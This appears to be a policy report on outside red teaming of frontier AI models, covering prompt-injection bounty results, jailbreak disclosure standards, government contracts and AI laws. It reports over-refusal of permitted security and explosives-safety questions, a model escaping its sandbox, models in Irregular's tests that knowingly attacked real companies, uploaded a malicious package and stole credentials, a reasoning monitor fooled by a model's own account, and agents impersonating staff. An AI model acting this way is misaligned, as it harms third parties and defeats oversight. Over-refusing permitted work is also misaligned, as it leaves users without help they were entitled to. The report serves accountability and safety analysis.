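Sonnet 5 refused far more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6, but the share of permitted requests it failed to complete roughly tripled, from 2.67% to 8.45%. Mythos 5 refused almost as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and completed nearly all the permitted ones, so better refusals didn't require Sonnet 5's loss of helpfulness. However, the test included only 61 permitted requests, so the drop of 5.8 percentage points amounts to fewer than four requests.

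On the broader set of harmless prompts, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% through the API and 1.54% in the app. It refuses to help with security work far more often, so these averages would mislead a security professional. Anthropic found that most of the increase in refusals on the broader set since Sonnet 4.6 came from prompts about explosives, where the model was sometimes too cautious about questions on safety procedures and regulation.

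### A week of prompt injections

Gray Swan ran a one-week bounty for Anthropic in which outside expert red teamers used prompt injections against Sonnet 5 and other models from several developers. The bounty covered 11 scenarios, and the red teamers didn't know which model they were attacking. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

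If anything, the conditions favoured Anthropic's competitors. Their models ran as customers would use them, possibly with extra safeguards, while the Claude models had none of the additional protections in Anthropic's products. Fable 5 was not included because the export controls had taken it off the market.

The rules probably made every model look more secure than it would be against a persistent attacker. Each red teamer could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, but any number of failed ones. A reliable attack therefore counted only once, while every earlier failure stayed in the total. This would lower attack success rates most for the weakest models, so the real gaps between models may be wider than the published ones.

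Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied overall, but their results also differed by kind of work. Attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.1% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 0.41% against Opus 4.8. When the agents used other software tools, 0.35% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 and none succeeded against Opus 4.8.

Anthropic commissioned more outside red teaming in some fields than in others. Sonnet 5 was less capable than models Anthropic had already released, so the company relied on automated tests for biological risks and held no expert red teaming sessions. It did no dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons either. This is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, but the lack of reported jailbreaks in those fields isn't evidence that specialists looked for them.

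### Fable 5.1 and a different standard

By September, Anthropic had changed what it reported about jailbreaks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. As an example of that severity, it describes a universal jailbreak that is easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help.

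This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that a specialist spent months developing and reported in confidence might not count as critical, because few attackers could obtain it. The new standard is closer to the danger the public faces at a given moment, but it is less informative about how the safeguards would fare against a well-funded attacker with months to spend.

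UK AISI may also have had no part in the testing. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had bypassed the institute for the first time. Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. If UK AISI didn't test those safeguards before release either, Anthropic went without the testers who had made the most progress against Fable 5.

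During testing, one outside partner unexpectedly found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated this as low severity and said it was reporting the incident for transparency.

Anthropic improved its measurement of over-refusal for this release. It sampled real cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them each model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though more than those of Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real traffic reflects what defenders ask for, which invented harmless prompts may not. The result still depends on how well the language model recognises defensive work.

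Part of the improvement came from a policy change. Anthropic now lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches customers. Defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't, so the rule distinguishes between them without requiring users to identify themselves. It will still block some honest researchers who study other companies' software.

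Anthropic increasingly relies on identity checks for users whom the safeguards still block. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's risk policy. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In its safety overview, OpenAI cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" but doesn't name the outside testers or say how many hours they worked, how often they succeeded or what weaknesses they found.

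The overview describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figures for the difference. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. OpenAI has had time to train the model against those attacks, so passing the test doesn't show how well Astra would withstand an attacker who invents new ones.

OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on difficult requests from real users and human red teamers. It found that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, but it does not report a rate for these over-refusals.

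OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence when they come from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. This makes the model harder to exploit for attackers who give themselves away early, but defenders whom OpenAI flags by mistake will meet more refusals than the published results suggest. It also complicates testing, because a red teamer with a flagged account would get different results from one with a clean account.

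### What developers leave out, and why

Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 tests is more specific than OpenAI's overview of Astra, but it is still incomplete. Anthropic reports how many hours 10a Labs spent and how many days Trajectory Labs spent, but not how many people worked on Trajectory Labs' project or how long ALICE spent. It also doesn't disclose what any of the firms received. Without ALICE's time, readers can't tell whether it failed after an afternoon or a month, which would support very different conclusions.

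The other large gap in developers' reports is how well repairs work. Anthropic gave a success rate for the fix that followed Amazon's report, when it had to explain why Fable 5 was safe to sell again. It published no comparable figures for the jailbreaks its hired testers found before the launch. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often a repair works the first time or how often testers get around it.

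The main reason for secrecy is that a published jailbreak helps attackers. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this by giving public techniques the highest score for discoverability. Anthropic also promises to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks, to share the new safeguards for independent testing, and to give the government its reports on misuse before publishing them. Officials may therefore learn details that customers never see. Anthropic has separate rules on what it can remove from its broader risk assessments, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to those rules.

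These reasons justify withholding prompts, attack software and the exact wording that evades a classifier, but they don't apply to most of the missing information. Anthropic could publish how many people ALICE assigned, how long they worked and whether Trajectory Labs' jailbreak still worked on the launch version, without showing an attacker how to repeat the jailbreak.

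## How developers and governments buy the work

A contract for red teaming sets the price and can also specify who keeps the attacks, whether the developer may train on them, and who may publish the results. Developers and vendors usually keep these contracts private. Governments disclose more because they have to announce many of their purchases, and they buy from several of the firms that also test for developers. Their notices are the best public evidence of what expert red teaming costs.

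### Five ways to sell to a developer

| Form of sale | What the buyer receives | Public prices |
|---|---|---|
| Managed engagement | A planned test, graded findings and a report, sometimes with scripts for re-testing | $720 for Toloka's four-hour job; none for a frontier developer |
| Sponsored prize pool | Attacks from a large crowd, usually on several developers' models | $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest; each sponsor's share is private |
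| Payment per valid finding | Attacks that meet a written standard | Up to $35,000 from Anthropic and $25,000 from OpenAI for a universal jailbreak |
| Subscription to an automated tool | Software that writes, runs and scores attacks | None for a frontier developer, though Microsoft's PyRIT is free |
| Licensed prompt set | Prompts and scoring rules that the buyer runs itself | None for a frontier developer |

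In a managed engagement, the developer pays for the work even if the testers find nothing. The developer may keep the test materials, as Toloka's frontier client did with its offline environments and scripts. The vendor also learns from the job, as Scale AI did when it drew its list of attack tactics from dozens of commercial engagements. A developer could therefore own the exact wording of an attack while the vendor uses the same tactic on a competitor's model. The developer also benefits from whatever the vendor learned from earlier customers.

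A prize pool spreads the cost among sponsors, but the organiser can reuse the attacks, as Gray Swan does for its Frontier Hazard Tracker and its attacker model. Sponsors also have less control over publication than they would in a private test. For example, Gray Swan, several developers and the British and American institutes published research from one contest.

A buyer who pays per finding owes nothing for failed attempts, so testers have to decide whether the prize is worth pursuing. Someone who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere would make $8,000 in a 160-hour month. Spending that month on a $35,000 bounty pays better on average only if the tester has at least a 23% chance of winning. As safeguards improve, that chance falls and the same bounty attracts less effort, which may be why Anthropic switched to hourly pay for its private test of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's biological bounty also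 placed failed attempts under a non-disclosure agreement.

The main ownership question with an automated tool is where the attacks go. A developer that runs open-source software on its own machines can keep all of them. If the vendor hosts the tool, the contract has to settle whether the vendor may store successful attacks or train its attacker model on them. This matters more now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a tool its competitors might otherwise use.

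The value of a licensed prompt set depends on secrecy. A developer can use each prompt to train its model or to test it, but not both. A buyer that needs to do both could train on part of the set and test on the rest. The vendor also has a reason to limit training, since it can't sell the prompts as a fresh test of a model that has already seen them.

### What the British government pays

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes UK AISI, has published the values of several contracts for work on attacks and safeguards. The notices appear on the government register Contracts Finder (2024), in Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, and in BidStats' *AISI DSIT offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* (2024).

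| Supplier | Work | Value | Dates | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Research on robust safeguards and a measure of hacking ability | £128,770 | January to March 2024 | Contracts Finder |
| Turing Innovations | Red teaming with human experts | £160,750 | Signed March 2024 | Find a Tender |
| Gray Swan | Private hacking exercises and tests of how easily attackers bypass the safeguards of AI agents | £440,000 | June to October 2024 | BidStats |
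| Pattern Labs | New attacks, defences against them and sets of requests that models should refuse | £459,875 | September 2024 to June 2025 | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | A map of the weak points and safeguards of selected closed systems | £298,630 | November 2024 to March 2025 | Contracts Finder |

The five contracts add up to about £1.5 million. Pattern Labs, which renamed itself Irregular in 2025, cost about £51,000 a month over nine months, and Gray Swan's second contract cost £110,000 a month. These prices are for research teams that invent attacks and build tests, so a developer would probably pay less for a vendor to run an existing test. Still, both monthly rates are far higher than the $720 price of Toloka's job.

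According to the British news site PublicTechnology, Pattern Labs spent the first month of its contract agreeing the scope with UK AISI's safeguards researchers, and then had to deliver attacks, defences and data continuously, with weekly meetings. The attacks had to resemble ones likely to occur in the real world, and covered both prompt injection and attacks on a model's training, such as poisoning its data. The contract excluded attacks that only interrupt a service or steal user data. Because the institute was buying working code as well as reports, it could run the same attacks on later models.

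The department awarded the January contract directly to Gray Swan. It also hired Turing Innovations without a competition, stating that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could do the work. By July 2025, it had received 18 bids for a £5 million research and evaluations contract, according to Find a Tender. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* names Rethink Priorities UK as the winner. The larger sum would have attracted more bidders anyway, so the 18 bids don't prove that the number of qualified firms had grown.

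According to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), UK AISI also paid Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations. The institute wanted the fund so that it could "massively increase" the number of tests it ran.

In January 2025 the department proposed a standing arrangement with many suppliers. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimates the arrangement's value at £19.5 million over three years and lists red teaming, safeguards, biology, chemistry and cyber misuse among the areas it would cover. Suppliers would have to handle sensitive government material and meet a basic cybersecurity standard. The notice invited firms to discuss the plan but didn't commit the department to buying anything.

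### Scale AI's agreement with the US government

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed a cooperative research and development agreement with Scale AI. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that Scale was the first outside evaluator the institute had authorised to assess models on its behalf.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) lets a government laboratory and an outside partner do research together. Under the rules in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), the laboratory may contribute staff, facilities and equipment but can't pay the partner, though the partner may pay the laboratory. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, warns agencies not to use a CRADA to avoid procurement rules when they mainly want to acquire something. In a purchase, the government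 specifies what it wants, usually invites competing offers, and pays the winner to deliver it.

CAISI also makes ordinary purchases. In an announcement of European work, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) counts an earlier CAISI award as its first major government contract for evaluations. Before the CRADA, Scale had also sold testing work to the government through a one-year Defense Department contract to devise a way of evaluating large language models.

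NIST publishes the standard terms of its CRADAs. Partners can agree exceptions, so Scale's terms may differ from the template in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018). Under the template:

- Both sides share the data the project produces and may use it for their own purposes, within the limits of the agreement.
- The partner can mark its trade secrets as proprietary. NIST may then use them only for the agreed research, and can't disclose them without consent unless the law requires it.
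- Before publishing, each side gives the other 30 days to check for trade secrets and patentable inventions.
- Neither side may use the other's name to advertise a related product, or imply that the agreement is an endorsement.
- Either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

Proprietary information can include data that the partner creates alone, on its own premises and at its own expense. If Scale wrote test questions that way, it might be able to restrict what NIST does with them. The publication clause lets a partner protect its secrets, but doesn't let it block a finding just because the finding is unwelcome.

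The government pays Scale AI nothing under a CRADA, so the company has to benefit in other ways. When Scale announced the agreement, it invited developers of any size to test their models with the company, using methods that Scale and the institute would develop together. A developer could have a model tested once and then decide whether to share the results with a network of government institutes. Scale argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

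If developers can decide whether to share their test results with the government, they have a strong incentive to share the good ones. After a bad result, a developer can fix the model, test again or say nothing. Officials who saw only the shared results would get too favourable a picture of the industry. The government could avoid this by requiring developers to register each test before they know the outcome.

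Scale has since pressed the government to buy more. In an essay on testing for national security, the company argues that agencies should commission outside evaluators to design and run tests in the riskiest fields before an emergency. Scale has an interest in that conclusion, but it has a point about timing, since a government that waits for a crisis will have no trusted test ready. Scale has also sought partners abroad, and announced a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Scale AI, 2025).

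### DualChem

The first benchmark from the CRADA took 20 months. Scale released DualChem in October 2026 to test how models handle chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. The original announcement had mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

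DualChem contains 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. CAISSI and other government specialists helped decide what the questions should cover. A question might ask, for example, how to synthesise a protein using a process that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. The questions contain no jailbreaks or openly harmful requests, so DualChem tests a model's judgement rather than its safeguards against an attacker.

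*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and that the best reached about 67%. Scale also gave dual-use chemistry tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in the subject. They scored about 32% without a language model and 48% with one. That is a substantial gain in test scores, but it doesn't show whether they could carry out the work in a laboratory.

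The models often identified a possible harmful use for a question but usually answered it anyway, which can be the right response. A chemist who asks how to purify a compound should normally get an answer, even if a criminal might ask the same thing. A model that refused whenever it identified a possible misuse would constantly refuse legitimate requests.

More worryingly, refusals had little to do with how risky a question was. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer when the reverse was true. "We actually don't see this dependency," Sehwag told FedScoop. The models' own severity ratings also agreed only weakly with the experts', so a developer couldn't fix the problem just by telling its model to refuse every question it rates as severe.

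Scale keeps the questions private, and Fenkell said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely available ones. As with Gray Swan's private test items, the secrecy has a drawback, because outside chemists can't judge whether Scale's experts distinguished sensibly between useful and dangerous help.

### Access without a purchase

The US government relies on developers' cooperation for most of its tests of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported further agreements in May 2026, which also allow joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* announced agreements with CAISI and UK AISI to test the company's models and safeguards.

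A developer willing to have its model tested may still not want to hand it over, and the government may not want to reveal its test questions. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to research a solution. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes software for computing on data held by different organisations.

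### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gives intelligence and security agencies a larger part in testing. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

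Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. If the partners then have the model for another month before the public release, the government could get access two months before the public.

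Thirty days would be a long test by recent standards, since UK AISI's reported results for Fable 5's launch safeguards covered only a few days. But the American process measures how well a model can hack, not whether an attacker could get past its safeguards. A model could score far above the NSA's threshold and still be fairly safe to sell if its safeguards worked, but the order doesn't require anyone to test them.

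The scheme is voluntary for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it will leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Developers who join may have to answer searching questions about their training data and red teaming results. The research service also notes that the order provides no new money and does not specify which organisations should do the technical work.

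The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But ten days after it was signed, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. Developers have no legal duty to join the scheme, but they now have a strong reason to cooperate, because a government that has already tested a model may be less likely to act suddenly after its release.

### The case for independent assessors

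The main objection to the classified process is that nobody outside it can catch a mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

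These centres' agreements with the agencies that sponsor them restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. This is an advantage over commercial vendors, many of which depend on income from the companies whose models they would assess. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already funds the centres Liu recommends. An assessor could be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic and still hesitate to tell its main customer that the benchmark is wrong. Publishing an unclassified account of how the assessors reached their conclusions would help address this problem.

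Another layer of review would also take time, and a developer might refuse to wait for it. Liu considers the cost manageable because the centres already hold government contracts. That addresses the start-up cost but not the 30-day limit. Unless the agencies' tests and the assessors' work ran at the same time, the 30 days would have to be split between them.

Liu's other proposal is that NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, based on what a partner does, so that others can judge who qualifies. The order has no public criteria, although early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws is valuable to any company that has to defend its systems.

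If the government adopted these proposals, commercial red teaming firms would gain little directly, because most of the new work would go to agencies and research centres. Firms could still benefit if developers paid them to find weaknesses before the government did.

### What the law requires in California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires disclosure but not outside testing. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they could comply by reporting that none were.

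A promise in the framework carries more weight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the clause that requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. If a developer's framework commits it to hiring outside red teamers before every major release, skipping them could break the law. This gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, such as outside testing "where appropriate", which let them decide when to buy it.

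Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach of California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to prescribe detailed practices, so the state should let companies design their own, make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies the means to check it. But they say California needs to strengthen its evaluation system. Without capable outside testers, the state would have to rely largely on the companies' own accounts. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so the same weakness could spread.

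The law probably still creates some demand. A developer that must disclose its use of outside evaluators will look bad if it used none while its competitors hired several. But that pressure encourages developers to hire a vendor they can name in the report, and does much less to ensure that the vendor gets enough time or access.

### Europe's stronger requirement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can do this testing themselves, but they may also sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

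The code lets developers skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as one that has already passed an assessment. The second is when they search early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call, and fail to find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

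The code is the clearest legal source of demand for outside testing, because developers of most new frontier models can no longer simply report that they used no outside testers. Demand is strongest in fields such as biology, where few firms have the necessary experts. The supply of testers also matters, because the code makes an exception for developers who search for a qualified tester and fail to find one. If the few qualified firms are fully booked, a developer can release a model without an outside evaluation and still follow the code.

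The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models. It can run its own evaluations and can require a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The office needs contractors to help with these tasks, according to the tender notice reproduced in lrvalstybe.lt's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the tender is worth €9,080,000 and has six lots, five of which cover particular risks, including hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

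FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work lasts three years and includes risk modelling, red teaming and regular briefings. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives the lot's budget as €1.8 million. That is €600,000 a year across six organisations, which would pay for a small permanent team but not for repeated expert attacks on every major model.

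SecureBio will supply evaluations it has developed, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones to fill gaps. It will also measure how well human experts do on the tests, so that the Commission can compare the models' scores with theirs. Reusing tests saves money, but each additional customer makes it harder to keep the questions secret.

The Commission's tender deals with part of that problem. According to AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. A contractor therefore can't sell them to developers, who could otherwise practise on the regulator's test.

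## The 2026 Irregular test failures and the independence of vendors

The European Commission can keep its own tests away from developers, but developers commission much of the outside testing, and several use the same vendors. In 2026 one of those vendors, Irregular, ran hacking tests in environments that should have been isolated but had an internet connection. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations. The four developers' cases became public one at a time between July 30 and September 18.

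Irregular was testing the models' hacking capabilities rather than trying to jailbreak them, so the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring used in the released products. The incidents are therefore no evidence of how strong those safeguards are. They still matter to buyers of red teaming, because jailbreak testers also handle unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, and their clients also depend on them to notice and report accidents.

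### What the models did

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By July 24, the company had suspended its cyber evaluations and found three incidents in six runs, all involving Irregular's environments.

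In each run, the model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it identified the system as real but carried on.

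Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by July 30 had not noticed anything.

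Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR, the non-profit evaluator, and found a set that its first search had missed. The fourth incident was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious. The first count was wrong even though Anthropic had full access to its own records and every reason to get it right. A vendor's assurance that no problems remain is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor also explains how it searched.

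### Four announcements in seven weeks

Anthropic told Irregular on July 27 what it had found, and Irregular began telling its other clients. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified it on July 29 that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. The model had also found and used credentials for the site. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular and promised a full retrospective, according to *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026) dates Meta's announcement to August 5.

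Google was the last to confirm its incidents, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped each time it identified the company as real.

| Developer | How it found out | First public statement | What it reported |
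|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, July 23 to 24 | July 30 | Three incidents, later four |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | One real website exploited |
| Meta | From Irregular, date not published | August 5 | One outside service exploited |
| Google | From Irregular, which says it told the developers in late July | September 18 | Three companies' systems entered |

On August 7, Martin reported that Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular later said it had already told every affected developer by then, so it knew that Google was one of them. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, but outsiders could only guess whether the fault had affected Google.

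Constantin argues that because the failures share a cause, one badly configured supplier, they show a problem with managing suppliers. They would have shown something about what models can do if four developers had independently lost control of four models. A shared supplier can expose several developers to the same mistake. It can also spread a warning quickly, as OpenAI heard about the fault two days after Irregular did. If there had been four separate vendors, Anthropic's discovery might not have led anyone to check the others.

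Noticing the fault took longer. Anthropic's first incident was in January, and neither company found it for about seven months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23, whether they kept network logs, and whose job it was to read them. Casar called Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter insufficient and pointed out that the company had looked only after OpenAI's announcement.

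### Irregular's reply and its critics

Irregular's August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, attributes the disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. The firm had fixed the issue before Anthropic's announcement. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known domain. It had also given the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, and nearly all the runs stayed inside the simulation. A spokesperson stressed to Martin that the incidents involved no sandbox escape.

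Irregular is right on the last point. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirm that their models used an open connection, unlike the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. But the claim about a single scenario conflicts with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario. The matching company name explains the Opus 4.7 attack but is unrelated to the PyPI package.

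The firm's critics concentrated on what it left out. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. Irregular gave no total, no dates and no way for an outsider to check its repairs. It also gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the risk that somebody registers a domain after the test is written. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly solve only the last of these. (The Record also complains that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified the victims. Its account does say so.)

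Irregular did publish one useful number, which is that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It also says that testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations. Suppose that the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and that each client's test involved 5,000 independent simulations. The chance of at least one incident in a single test would be

$$1-0.9999^{5000} \approx 39\%$$

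and across four such tests it would be about 86%. A rate that sounds negligible for one simulation can make an accident likely for a firm that runs so many.

Irregular also argued that the case reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. That is a reasonable claim about ability, but Anthropic's later work found large differences in behaviour. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

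Anthropic then built a similar test with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their rates may differ on the real internet. Still, Irregular's open connection exposed a fault in Mythos 5 that Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed.

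The companies haven't given a consistent account of why the connection was open. *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that staff had not configured the isolation controls and that the firm fixed this the same day. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations about internet access. A technical check before each run would catch a configuration error, but if the two sides disagree about what the configuration should be, they need a written specification first.

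### New terms for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them with new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of anyone who tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run the test in a hardened environment that can reach only the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
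- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- List the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear order even if the connection is open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
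- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end any run that leaves the permitted area.

The monitor also needs information on what the test permits. Anthropic found that one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and learns about incidents. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular cut off internet access for all models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

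Testers disagree about whether to restore internet access. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in late August that developers and security firms were reconsidering their methods. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so offline tests can underestimate the danger. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline is a basic control. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival vendor Gray Swan, suspected that the industry needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt has the better argument for these incidents, since Irregular concedes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most of them.

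Accidents have continued under the new terms. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October involving Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that had attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but they reached no private data.

The terms also give developers more influence over their testers. A vendor that wants to test an unreleased Claude model online must now work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives Anthropic a say in how realistic the test of its own model will be.

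### Who pays the vendor and what else it sells

Developers already had a good deal of influence over outside testing. As The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out, outside evaluators work under contract to the companies they assess, and those companies generally set the conditions. A vendor can honestly report everything it finds and still give a flattering picture if the client chose an easy subject, allowed only two days for testing or published only the good results.

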